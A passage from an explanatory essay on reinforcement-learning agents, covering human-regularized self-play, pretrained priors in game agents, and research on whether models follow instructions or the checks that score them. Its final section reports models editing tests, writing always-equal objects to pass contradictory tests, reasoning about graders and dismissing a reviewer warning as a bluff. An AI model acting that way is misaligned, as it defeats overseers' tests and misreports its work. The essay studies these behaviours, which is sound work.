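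A simple case is two drivers who meet on a narrow road and each pick a side. Both earn 1 if they pick the same side (each driver's own left, say) and 0 otherwise. An agent that starts blank and plays against copies of itself begins near fifty-fifty. Whichever side gets ahead by chance earns more reward, so training pushes the agent towards it. About half of runs end with every copy keeping left and half with every copy keeping right, and both kinds of agent earn a perfect score in self-play. But if 95% of human drivers keep left, the first kind earns 0.95 on average with people and the second earns 0.05. More self-play can't fix this, since the copies already agree perfectly.

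The remedy is a KL penalty that ties the agent to a model of human play, with the same formula as the optimum under a KL penalty for language models. Let τ(*a*) be the probability that the human model gives to action *a*, *u*(*a*) the expected reward of that action against the current partner, and β the strength of the penalty. The agent then plays

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) exp(*u*(*a*)/β)

If every copy currently keeps right, keeping left earns 0 and keeping right earns 1. With β = 0.5, left gets a weight of 0.95 and right gets 0.05 × e², or 0.37, so the agent keeps left 72% of the time. Repeating the calculation against this new partner raises that to about 99%. With β = 0.1, right gets 0.05 × e¹⁰, or about 1,100, so the copies keep right. A weak penalty therefore preserves a human convention only if training starts near it. With a strong penalty, the agent can move to the human convention even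 if training starts from a different one.

Bakhtin and colleagues applied this idea to Diplomacy in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). Their two Diplodocus agents used a range of penalty strengths to model other players and a weaker penalty to choose their own moves, so they could expect human behaviour from others while playing better than people do. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, both agents had higher average scores than every participant who played more than two games. The tournament doesn't measure exactly what human data added, because DORA never faced a comparable human field in the seven-player game and the algorithms differ in other ways. But together with DORA's results against human-based agents, it is good evidence that the added human model solved the problem.

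Cicero, which a team at Meta presented in *Science* in 2022, played the full game, including the conversation between players. A language model, pretrained on general text and then trained on messages from human Diplomacy games, wrote its messages. A separate planning module, trained by RL that similarly kept it close to human play, chose the moves that the messages were meant to support. In 40 games of an anonymous online league, Cicero earned more than double the average human score and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Skill at self-play would have been of little use to Cicero if it had not shared a language and expectations with its human partners.

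### People without their usual knowledge

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how people play when their prior knowledge doesn't help. They couldn't give people a blank start, so they altered a simple platform game to make familiar knowledge useless, leaving its underlying structure the same. In the original game, the player had to climb ladders, avoid enemies and reach a princess, which usually took people about two minutes.

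When the researchers replaced the objects with plain coloured blocks, so that nothing looked like a ladder or an enemy, people took more than four minutes. When harmful things were drawn as attractive ones and the reverse, they took about six. Hiding which parts of the screen were objects slowed them more than hiding what the objects meant. Removing several kinds of knowledge together raised the time to over 20 minutes.

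An RL agent with no prior knowledge needed about four million actions to learn the original game, while people needed roughly 3,000. Removing the meaning of the objects made little difference to the agent, because the pictures had never meant anything to it. Much of the human advantage in a new game therefore comes from knowledge people already have, and the misleading version shows that this knowledge hurts their performance when it is wrong.

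### Pretrained models against blank networks

A pretrained model brings some of the same knowledge to a game. In *Odysseus*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads both images and text, to play Super Mario Land on the Game Boy. At each turn, the model received the current screen and a description of the controls, wrote a few lines describing the screen and what to do, and named up to two buttons to press. Its reward was the distance Mario moved forward that turn. They compared it, on one difficult stretch of the first level, with a small network that learned the same stretch from random weights.

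The network trained from scratch needed roughly twice as many samples to reach similar peak performance, and it did so only after the researchers had cut its 22 possible button combinations to eight that people tend to use. With all 22, it progressed slowly. Pretraining therefore let the language model learn faster and with less manual engineering, but didn't clearly raise its peak performance.

The two setups also differed in other ways. The pretrained model had 8 billion parameters, received written instructions and used an update rule that ignored worse-than-average actions. Batch sizes differed, and the blank network trained on each batch four times, compared with once for the pretrained model. The sample count also leaves out how much computing each sample takes. Writing up to 1,024 tokens for every move takes far more computing than running a small network once, so the blank network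 may well have needed less computing overall. The curves average as few as two runs. The twofold figure is suggestive evidence about pretraining, and it applies to one stretch of one game.

Knowledge alone was not enough for good play. Before training, Shi and colleagues' model covered an average of 270 out of a possible 2,316 units of distance on the first five levels, and much larger models did little better, with GPT-5.4 averaging 310. After training on all five levels, their model reached 1,512. The training began with a short round of imitation on about 5,000 frames that a stronger model had annotated, followed by RL. Imitation produced no improvement by itself, but RL that skipped it and started from the original model reached 1,355.

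Shi and colleagues tested the trained model at positions from five levels that its RL training had left out, though its earlier imitation training had included them. It did 41.5% better there on average than the original model. On all 32 levels of another game, Super Mario Bros., it did 23.1% better. These gains are much smaller than the more than fivefold gain when the model played the training levels from the start. Even at hand-picked positions within the training levels, the gain was only 32.2%. Part of what the model learned was probably specific to the situations it met in training, though a run that begins partway through a level isn't directly comparable with one from the start.

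Nobody ran these transfer tests on the blank network, so they can't show whether pretraining made the skill more general. Unlike an AlphaGo Zero network, which can only play Go, the pretrained model had other abilities, and the tests do show that it kept them. Its scores on three general benchmarks of questions about images changed by less than two percentage points.

Hanna and Corrado ran a much smaller and cleaner experiment. Their agents moved around a 5×5 grid and could also output the letters A, B and C, which had no effect on the grid. One group first learned by imitation from an agent that went to the lower right corner after outputting A and the upper left after B, switching between the two at random. The other group began with random weights. Both groups then had to visit the lower right corner followed by the upper left, with a single reward of 1 at the end. Each group had two versions,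 only one of which could output the letters.

The two blank agents never learned the task because they found the reward too rarely to learn from it. The pretrained agent with letters learned fastest. A trained copy output A, walked to the lower right, output B, and walked to the upper left. The pretrained agent without letters also learned, but needed many more rounds. Hanna and Corrado found that it could trigger its old habits by moving, since a few steps down made it likely to continue towards the lower right corner.

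The pretrained and blank agents differ in very little besides their starting weights, a level of control that no other study here achieves. But the experiment is a toy, and its pretraining consisted of exactly the two halves of the later task, so it tests a prior that fits the task almost perfectly. A prior that covered only one half might have helped much less.

### Small networks that learn from large ones

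A network can also start with random weights and still receive human knowledge from a teacher. In *ZeroHero*, Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026) trained small language agents of 5 to 50 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest models. Each agent started with random weights, learned to imitate a large pretrained model's successful attempts, and then trained by RL in the same environment. They tested the method in Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, in a simulated online shop, and in text-based household tasks where the agent had to ask about missing instructions.

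An agent that learns from a teacher and then trains by reward can surpass the teacher. On the household tasks, the RL-trained agent succeeded 74.4% of the time on unseen tasks, against 67.9% for the 26-billion-parameter model that had taught it. In Crafter, a 5-million-parameter agent also passed its teacher's average of 12 achievements during training. In the shop, however, the best agent reached 67.2%, below its teacher's 70%.

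A 12.6-million-parameter version that played Crafter from images went from 8.96 achievements after imitation to 18.48 after 50 million decisions of RL, and 19.19 after a billion. Sorokin and colleagues compare these results with published scores of 16.90 for GPT-6 Astra and 15.00 for Claude Opus 5. The large models played from text under a different protocol and, unlike the small one, hadn't trained on Crafter for millions of decisions. The result is a good example of what specialised practice can do, as with the game agents, which used one network per task.

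Every agent in the study received demonstrations, so the study has no condition in which an agent learned without outside knowledge. The demonstrations came from models trained on human text, and the small agents learned about the environment and a limited amount of English from them. These agents learned "from scratch" only in the sense that their weights started untrained, whereas AlphaGo Zero also learned without human game data.

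Sorokin and colleagues also varied how closely RL kept the agent to its teacher. One version used reward alone. The other added periodic lessons from the teacher and a KL penalty that kept the agent's language close to what it was at the end of imitation. The added supervision raised success in the shop from 50.0% to 67.2% and added about one achievement in Crafter, but it lowered validation success on the household tasks from 93.3% to 83.3%. They don't explain the difference, but staying close to the teacher can only help as far as the teacher's way of doing the task is good.

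Training on reward alone also changed the agents' language. In Crafter, 71.9% of responses from the reward-only agent repeated the marker that introduces an action, compared with 3.1% for the agent with added supervision and none before RL. The agents had trained for different lengths of time, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The cause resembles that of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese. The reward depended on what the agent did, and only imitation trained it to write like a person.

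### When a head start helps

A prior helps most when rewards are rare and the prior already contains the steps that lead to them. This was true of the grid experiment and, to a large extent, of StarCraft. A prior matters less when the learner has exact rules to search with, a result from every game and an enormous number of games to play, as AlphaGo Zero did. Odysseus lies in between, because it gave a reward at every turn and the blank network eventually succeeded. AlphaGo Zero is therefore a poor guide to what a blank network could do in an office or on the web, where none of its advantages is available.

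A prior can also hold a learner back. A network that only imitates is unlikely to become much better than its examples. RL can often remove this limit, as it did for the small agents that surpassed their teachers, but a penalty for departing from the prior can keep RL from moving away from a mediocre habit, which is a plausible explanation of the household result. Wrong knowledge is worse than none at first, as it was for the people who faced misleading pictures. In a cooperative game, though, staying close to human play is part of the skill, because the best move depends on what human partners expect.

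All of these comparisons measure how well an agent earns a given score, which makes them much better evidence about skill than about goals. The two Go networks ranked moves differently, but both guided a search for winning moves. In Odysseus, the model's instructions were to collect coins and power-ups when safe and to finish the game by rescuing Princess Daisy, while its reward counted only distance. Shi and colleagues scored the trained model on distance too, so their experiment can't show whether it would turn back for a coin, as its instructions suggest, or run past it, as its reward encourages.

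## Game agents that are told their goal in words

Some game agents, unlike Odysseus, have a goal that changes from one episode to the next, and the reward changes with it. These agents use a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal *g* as well as an observation *o* and assigns each action *a* a probability π(*a* | *o*, *g*). The same weights can therefore produce different actions in the same situation when the goal differs. A language model also takes a goal as input, through its prompt, but AlphaGo Zero does not.

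Researchers have built systems that fall between AlphaGo Zero and a language-model agent, some starting from untrained networks and others from language models that could already read. The two differ in four ways: starting point, training environment, source of the goal, and where the agent acts after training. Each system in between keeps some of these differences and removes others.

### Goals written as formulas

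XLand is a simulator in which a program generates both the landscape and the rules of the game. Players move around a 3D arena of platforms and ramps, see it in first person, and can carry objects. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents in XLand from scratch.

A goal in XLand is a formula. Its smallest parts are statements that the simulator can check at any moment, such as "I am holding the yellow sphere" or "the purple sphere is near my opponent". Statements joined by "and" make an option, and options joined by "or" make a goal. Let φᵢⱼ be 1 if statement *j* of option *i* is true in state *s* and 0 if it is false. The reward at each step is

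*r*(*s*) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(*s*)

The minimum over an option's statements is 1 only if all of them are true, and the maximum over the options is 1 if at least one option is fully true. The agent therefore earns 1 for every step at which its goal holds. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. In hide and seek, each player's goal is a single statement, "I see my opponent" for the seeker and "my opponent does not see me" for the hider. With about 200 available statements and up to three options of three statements each, there are more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

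The agent receives an image, some information about whether it is holding an object, and its own goal formula. It doesn't receive the other players' goals or the reward. The designers also built the structure of goals into the network. One part learns to predict which of the goal's statements are currently true, and another estimates how much reward the agent would get by focusing on each of the goal's options.

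Most randomly generated tasks are too hard or too easy for an untrained agent to learn from, so Stooke and colleagues tested each task before training on it. The agent and a random policy each played the task ten times, and training used it only if the agent reliably beat the random policy, the random policy did badly, and the agent rarely scored very high. The team trained several agents in parallel, each with its own thresholds for this test, and periodically replaced weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones. The best agent then taught a new generation, and this was repeated for five generations. In the first two, agents earned reward for making their goal true and then for making it false again, which encouraged them to explore. Agents trained with the task filter and this reward scheme earned some reward on 84% of test tasks after 16 billion steps, while agents trained without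 them learned nothing meaningful.

The final agent earned some reward on 95% of 11,746 test tasks left out of training, including every one that people could solve. This is a low bar, since one successful step out of 900 is enough. A stricter measure compares the agent with the best mixture of the team's trained agents. The agent's median score was 112% of the mixture's, and it scored at least 82% on nine games in ten. It also played versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that it had not seen in training. About 30 minutes of further training on a new task often improved its performance greatly, while agents trained on the same task from scratch often failed completely.

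*Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) contrasts DeepMind's XLand agents with AlphaZero, which had to train separately on each game. Both started from random weights, so random weights alone don't make an agent narrow. Much of AlphaZero's narrowness comes from training on one game. The XLand agents' breadth is still limited to XLand, where objects come in three colours and four shapes, and the goal formulas can't express instructions such as "be careful" or "write an email".

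XLand agents are told their goal, as language models are, and they train on a huge range of tasks, which removes part of the difference in environment. They still start without pretraining and stay in a closed simulator, which also runs the held-out games. Unlike in work on a computer, the simulator calculates the reward from the goal itself. The reward therefore always matches the instruction, so XLand can't show which one an agent would follow if they conflicted.

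### Learning a new game within a few tries

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team produced something similar by RL from scratch, without pretraining on text.

Their agent, AdA, trained in a version of XLand with extra rules. For example, when a yellow sphere came near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The game could hide some or all of these rules, so the agent had to experiment. In each training episode, AdA played the same task one to six times. The simulator reset the world after every try but left the agent's memory intact, so an agent that used its early tries to discover the rules earned more reward on later ones. In testing, AdA's weights stayed fixed, so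 any improvement between tries came from its memory.

AdA scored higher with more tries on more than 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, both AdA and human players improved with practice, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply. Human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so comparing improvement is more reliable than comparing the scores themselves. One task that people could solve but AdA could not required using one object as a tool to move another. That situation is extremely rare in XLand, and people had presumably learned about tools elsewhere.

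Among these systems, the team also ran the most direct test of task variety. It trained networks of matching sizes on either a pool of 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds combined with 50,000 games) or a pool of 25 billion (50,000 worlds with 500,000 games). Networks trained on the larger pool scored higher on held-out tasks, most clearly on the harder ones, and the gap was wider for larger networks. The team suggested that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a smaller pool.

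Each condition used a single training run, but the team saw little variation between runs in other experiments, and only the task pool differed between conditions, so this is good evidence that variety widens an agent's skill. But variety alone was not enough. Agents trained on tasks drawn uniformly from the pool did much worse than agents whose training focused on tasks at the limit of their ability, and a network without an attention-based memory hardly adapted at all.

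AdA differs from a language-model agent in the same ways as the first XLand agent, except that AdA, like a language-model agent, can use feedback it receives after training.

### Human play before reward

The opposite case is an agent that has a human prior but no stated goal. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained a game agent in the same stages as a chatbot. The agent played *Bleeding Edge*, a team-based console game, and its task was to run from a starting point to one of three jump pads, which takes a good player about ten seconds. A policy that acted at random never reached a jump pad.

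Their counterpart of a base model was a network of 103 million parameters that learned to predict human players' controller inputs from the screen, using 9,875 hours of recorded play. It reached one of the jump pads 56% of the time, and its choice of pad roughly followed human habits. Supervised fine-tuning on 300 successful runs raised that success rate to 89%. A network trained only on those 300 runs failed about twice as often as the pretrained one and recovered less well after straying off course.

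Jelley and colleagues then trained a reward model to prefer runs that ended at one particular pad, using preferences generated by a fixed rule instead of by people, and used RL to push the agent towards that pad. A day of training was enough when the preferred pad was on the left, but when it was on the right, the agent reached it only about 40% of the time after the same amount of training. The fine-tuned agent almost never went to the right-hand pad from the right-hand starting points, where only 1% of its successful runs to that pad began, so in half of all episodes the reward had almost nothing to reinforce.

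The language-model experiments had the same sampling problem, but this setting is simple enough to plot on a map. The earlier fine-tuning had made the problem worse. Jelley and colleagues found that RL could steer the original imitation model more evenly in both directions, though with a lower final success rate. They solved the problem by first fine-tuning the agent on the 20% of its own runs that the reward model scored highest, so that it produced more of the wanted behaviour before RL began.

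The study removes much of the difference in starting point, since the agent began RL with a broad range of human behaviour, though from only one game and without language. The other differences remain, because the agent trained and acted in one part of one game and its input did not include its goal. Changing the jump pad therefore required a new round of training, whereas an XLand agent would only have needed a new formula.

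### A language model inside the agent

Researchers have also tried to give game agents knowledge from text, often testing them in BabyAI, a grid world where agents receive commands in ordinary language. Some use a pretrained language model only as an encoder, which turns text into numbers that a separate network learns to act on. Others let the language model choose the actions and train it directly by reward.

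*PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on *Detective*, a text adventure in which the player solves a mystery. A language model that simply chose actions scored low and stayed there, and training it end to end by reward didn't help much. An agent that used a frozen language model as an encoder improved steadily but levelled off below the paper's own system. Some of the failed variants were run only once, and the researchers were comparing their own method with others, so the results are only moderate evidence for this ranking.

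Their system combines a language model of 3 billion parameters with a search like AlphaGo Zero's. A text game gives the program no rules to search with, so a second network, the world model, learns from play to predict what each action leads to. The search runs on those predictions. At the current position, PriorZero replaces *P*, the move probabilities that guide such a search, with

*P*(*a*) = (1 − α) π_world(*a*) + α π_language(*a*), with α = 0.5

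Here π_world comes from the world model and π_language from the language model, which first describes the situation and then rates the available actions. Suppose the world model has been trained on little of the game and gives "open the window" a probability of 2%, while the language model gives it 60%. The search starts from 31% and tries the action early. If the predicted results are poor, the search moves on to other actions. The search uses only the world model at later positions, because they exist only as its internal numbers and not as text that a language model could read.

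Training alternates between the two networks. The world model learns from the games, and its estimates of future reward then show which of the language model's actions turned out better than expected. A KL penalty keeps the language model close to its original version.

Xiong and colleagues built PriorZero by adding a pretrained prior to the planner UniZero, and compared the two on four text adventures. PriorZero reached high scores much earlier in two games. In *Detective* it started behind and then overtook UniZero, and in the long dungeon game *Zork I* it finished higher. Both agents played the same games with the same scoring, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that knowledge from text helps when rewards are rare. However, the prior may include knowledge of these particular games, since *Zork I* dates from 1980 and guides to it are easy to find online.

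PriorZero therefore removes part of the difference in starting point. The other differences remain in the text adventures, because each agent learns one game, in a closed simulator, with the game's score as its goal. Xiong and colleagues also report gains in BabyAI, which supplies an instruction as well.

DeepMind's SIMA (2024) is a broader agent that follows written instructions in several commercial video games, seeing the screen and controlling a keyboard and mouse. It learned mainly by imitating people, and Jelley and colleagues cite it as a sign that imitation on large and varied data can generalise to new games. DeepMind reported that an agent trained on all but one of the games did nearly as well on the missing one, on average, as an agent trained only on that game. SIMA 2 (2025) is built around a version of Gemini, DeepMind's large language model, and DeepMind reported that it had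 a higher success rate than SIMA in games it had not trained on.

The SIMA agents start from pretrained components and are given their goals in words, so they differ little from language models in these respects. They also train on many worlds, and the remaining difference is that they act only in virtual ones. Their results on held-out games are impressive, but don't show whether the pretrained components or the many training games were responsible. The first SIMA is also weak evidence about learning from reward, because it learned by imitation.

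### Language models trained on games

In the most extreme case, the agent is itself a language model trained on the game. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) converts more than 360 game tasks into text. Each task shows the game as a grid of characters with a legend, and the model replies with a named action, such as a move to the right.

Pretrained models could play some of these games without training on them, and Qwen3.8-27B beat the smaller Qwen3.5-4B on 270 of 303 tasks. Performance also depended heavily on the format of the game's observations. In Craftax, a long game of survival and exploration, GPT-5.6 Sol earned 11.4% of the maximum reward from the grid of characters, 3.7% from the original pixels, and 0.3% from a list of each square's coordinates and contents. Each score is an average over five episodes, and the formats don't carry exactly the same information.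 Even so, the gap suggests that broad knowledge doesn't keep an agent's skill from depending on how the task is presented.

For the main training experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B by reward on 100 of the tasks, for 100 updates of 1,024 episodes each. Its average return on new instances of those tasks, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.012 to 0.319. They then tested it on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles and problems in areas such as algebra and graphs, each answered in a single response. For comparison, they used the same method to train one copy of the model on 100 mathematics problems and another on 100 programming problems.

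| Training | Reasoning Gym accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 56.04% |
| 100 programming problems | 58.98% |
| 100 mathematics problems | 62.29% |
| 100 game tasks | 63.48% |

The result is only weak evidence that games are especially good training. The model gained 6.25 points from mathematics training, compared with 7.44 from game training, and mathematics training did better when the researchers lowered the limit on answer length to 2,000 or 8,000 tokens. Part of the gain from game training probably came from the model finishing more answers within the limit, since 22.55% of its answers ran into the limit before training and 6.54% did afterward. Mathematics and programming training also reduced these cut-offs. Game training produced no clear improvement on competition mathematics or on repairing real software.

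There was only one training run for each subject, so the games' small lead over mathematics might disappear if the experiment were repeated. The mathematics problems were also a fixed set of 100, while each game task could produce new situations, so the games may have helped because they were games or because they repeated less. Creus Castanyer and colleagues left transfer to entirely unseen games for future work, whereas SIMA and the XLand agents were tested on it.

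GlyphBench completely removes the difference in starting point, and its policy reads its task in the prompt. Its training games are still closed simulators with exact scores. It also tests the model on reasoning problems outside those games, but there the model only writes an answer and cannot affect anyone's files.

### Varied practice and prior knowledge

| System | Knowledge before RL | Training tasks | Source of the goal | Tests after training |
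|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLand agent, AdA | None | Very large numbers of generated 3D games | A formula in the input | Held-out games in the same simulator |
| *Bleeding Edge* agent | Human play of that game | One short task | A learned reward, absent from the input | The same task |
| PriorZero | Text, in one of its two networks | One game at a time | The score, with a written command in BabyAI | The same game |
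| SIMA agents | Pretrained networks and human play | Many commercial games | Written instructions | Held-out games |
| GlyphBench policy | Text | 100 text games | Written rules, with a score | New instances of the games, and reasoning problems |

The first row gives the clearest case for varied practice. These agents knew nothing beforehand, so whatever they could do in a new game came from training and the design of the network. AdA's pool experiment shows the same thing in a simpler comparison. The agents' ability extends only to new games made from the same pieces, and it took a lot of training. AdA trained for 100 billion steps, whereas the GlyphBench policy took at most about 52 million actions (102,400 episodes of up to 512 actions each), though each action could involve thousands of tokens of reasoning.

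The evidence that prior knowledge helps is PriorZero's advantage over UniZero, the *Bleeding Edge* agent's lower failure rate, and the larger Qwen model's lead in games that neither model had trained on for the test. In all three, the pretrained system performed better or learned faster while the game's scoring stayed the same. Prior knowledge also seems to let skills transfer between kinds of task. The GlyphBench policy improved at algebra after playing games because it could already do some algebra.

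We can't tell from these systems how much pretraining and varied practice each contribute. Stooke and colleagues did not test a pretrained agent in XLand, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues did not train a network from scratch on their 100 games or train Qwen on only a few of them. The two also overlap, because pretraining on text is itself varied practice. Predicting the next word of a recipe, a proof and a quarrel takes different skills. But people had already solved most of the problems in the text, while the XLand agents had to find solutions themselves.

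A better experiment would train blank and pretrained copies of the same network, one of each on a few games and one of each on many, and test all four on the same unseen games. Choosing how to state the goals would be difficult. Written instructions would give the pretrained copies an advantage that has little to do with the games, because the blank ones would also have to learn to read. Formulas like XLand's would be fairer, but they would remove much of the meaning that pretrained knowledge depends on, as the plain coloured blocks did for the people who played the altered platform game.

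## Tests of whether agents pursue a fixed score or an instructed goal

In XLand the reward always matched the stated goal. A language model's prompt sometimes conflicts with the check that decides its reward, so experiments can test which of the two the model follows.

AlphaGo Zero had only the score to pursue, and because the scoring rule never changed, its network never needed to represent that rule. The essay *Physics of RL* describes the extreme case, a policy that has memorised a look-up table of good actions for every training environment.

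In outcome-based RL, a table like that would soon run out of entries, because each prompt sets a different task with its own check. A policy that scores well across these tasks has to read the prompt. It may also learn to predict what the check contains, since passing the check earns the reward.

### Three policies with similar scores

An instruction-follower does what the prompt asks. A check-satisfier works out what will pass the check and does that, whether or not the prompt asked for it. A habit-driven policy repeats whatever earned reward on similar-looking tasks, without working out what the prompt asks or what will pass the check.

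Suppose training uses 1,000 coding tasks, and 50 of them have wrong tests that fail a program that does what the prompt asks. If all three policies program well, the instruction-follower scores 950 and the check-satisfier scores 1,000. The habit-driven policy might have learned to copy the expected outputs from the test file into its program whenever a test fails, in which case it also scores 1,000 as long as it can read the test file.

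The 950 sound tasks give all three the same reward, so only the 50 with wrong tests push training toward one over another. Under DeepSeek-AI's update rule, if one answer in a group of 16 matches the wrong tests and the rest follow the prompt, the matching answer gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the others about −0.3. A model that cheats in 1% of its answers would produce at least one cheat in about 7 of the 50 groups, which is enough for training to start reinforcing cheating.

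Correcting the 50 tests would remove this pressure, but all three policies would then earn 1,000. The reward would therefore not push a model that had already learned to aim at satisfying the checks to change back.

### A coin that moved

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known demonstration that an agent can learn the wrong goal. The researchers trained agents from scratch on CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically. The agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

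Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skill in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the intended one. It differs from the collapse of the Pong agents, which lost their skill, and from reward hacking, which earns a high score. The CoinRun agents scored badly on the original reward, which had been correct throughout. Reaching the coin and going right had earned the same points in training.

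The size of the effect depends on how one counts, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may come only from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also looked for the goal inside the agent, which used one network to choose actions and another to estimate future reward. The second network gave high values to positions at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, even though its value estimates were highest just before the wall. So one network had learned something like "move right" and the other something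 like "be at the wall", which is closer to a pair of habits than to a single mistaken goal.

Varying the coin's position during training largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins placed throughout the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere.

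This remedy probably does not carry over to language models. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, point out that variety works by including cases where the wrong goal scores badly. For example, an agent that always runs right scores badly once the coin moves. But a model that aims to pass the checks, and is good at it, scores well on every task the designers add, so extra tasks give training nothing to correct.

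The original CoinRun failure also seems less likely in a language model. The game agent had to infer its goal from whatever coincided with reward, whereas a pretrained model can read "collect the coin" and already knows what a coin is. The language model has difficulty when the instruction conflicts with the check used to score it.

### When the tests contradict the instructions

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created such disagreements on purpose in *ImpossibleBench*. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench, where a model repairs bugs in real software projects with many files, and 103 puzzles from LiveCodeBench, where it writes a single function. They then had a language model alter the tests so that no correct program could pass. In the "one-off" version, one expected answer is wrong, so that, for example, a function that should return 2 must return 3 to pass. In the "conflicting" version,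 a new test contradicts an existing one. The instructions say that the written specification takes priority over the tests, so any model that passes has violated the instructions.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench puzzles.

| Conflicting tests | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, strict prompt | 54% | 49% | 50% |
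| SWE-bench, looser prompt | 66% | – | 55% |
| SWE-bench, strict prompt and an option to stop | 9% | 12% | A much smaller fall |
| LiveCodeBench, strict prompt | 1% | 33% | – |
| LiveCodeBench, the two loosest prompts | Over 85% | Over 85% | – |

The strict prompt told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to shape its code around the tests. The loosest prompt told it to meet the specification and pass all the tests, so a model that cheated under that prompt was partly following instructions. But the second-loosest prompt didn't ask the model to pass any tests, and GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time.

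The models also cheated in different ways. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mainly changed the tests, though every prompt forbade it. GPT-5 once wrote a class whose objects counted as equal to any string, so two contradictory comparisons were both true.

None of the three policies explains all of this. A model that only tried to satisfy the checks would have cheated about as often under every prompt, because the tests were the same, and so would a model with a fixed habit. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 1% on the puzzles under a strict prompt, which therefore looks like instruction-following. But under a similarly strict prompt, it still cheated on more than half of the SWE-bench tasks. This may be partly because the standard setup made models continue for a fixed number of turns and reported the failed tests after each submission, so objecting didn't end the task. When Zhong and colleagues let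 models hand the problem to a human, the two OpenAI models usually stopped cheating.

ImpossibleBench tested finished models but not the same models before RL, so it can't show that reward training caused the cheating. It also records what a model did, not what the model expected to be rewarded for. The models it tested date from 2025, but cheating has continued since then. Højmark and colleagues note that when METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, examined GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, it recorded the highest cheating rate of any public model it had tested with one of its standard set-ups.

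### Reasoning about the grader

Models that reason in text before acting sometimes write about how someone will score them. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked this reasoning over part of o3's RL, before the model had any safety training. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario given in the task, as when a board game player acts on something their character couldn't know.

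On tests of whether the model would behave well, the share of answers that included a stated suspicion of being tested in this way rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of its training tasks were tests of this kind. Metagaming in the broader sense also rose on difficult engineering problems. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because in one test metagaming became more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

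Incentives affected how much the model reasoned about being evaluated. In one test, this reasoning increased over training when the researchers told the model that a high quiz score would block its deployment, but not when they told it that a low score would.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tests this conflict with a very simple task. The prompt asks for one kind of number, odd or even, and a field labelled as the reward hints that the other kind will score. Over the same stretch of o3's training, the model followed the hint more and more often. It did so when the label was "score" or "grade", but not when it was "cost" or "loss", which suggests that it was responding to the label's meaning and not just to an odd piece of text. Late in training it would decode the hint even from a notoriously unreadable programming language. It sometimes followed the hint even after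 the prompt described doing so as misaligned and warned that a human would review its reasoning. In some of those cases, the model dismissed the warning as a bluff in its reasoning.

The released, safety-trained version of o3 followed the hint less often, but that doesn't settle much about its motives. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, where the model had an incentive to falsify a log, safety training cut metagaming from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model had come to act well for better reasons or had only stopped writing down the old ones. In an impossible coding task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use, and manual review confirmed it in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

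The LessWrong post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* argues that the whole category is confused, because any capable language model will reason about where its input came from, and an artificial scenario prompts it to do so. This is a fair objection to treating every mention of a grader as a sign of bad motives. It is weaker against the toy environment, where the model read a clear request and did the opposite.

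### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model can act on a belief without mentioning it, so its written reasoning is weak evidence of why it made a choice. Højmark and colleagues therefore measured whether a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. They define reward-seeking as how much the behaviour changes.

Telling the model in the prompt what the grader likes doesn't work well, because a capable model may suspect a trap. Instead, the researchers fine-tuned it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, that presented the grader's preference as fact. The documents never showed an AI acting on the preference, so the model had no example to imitate.

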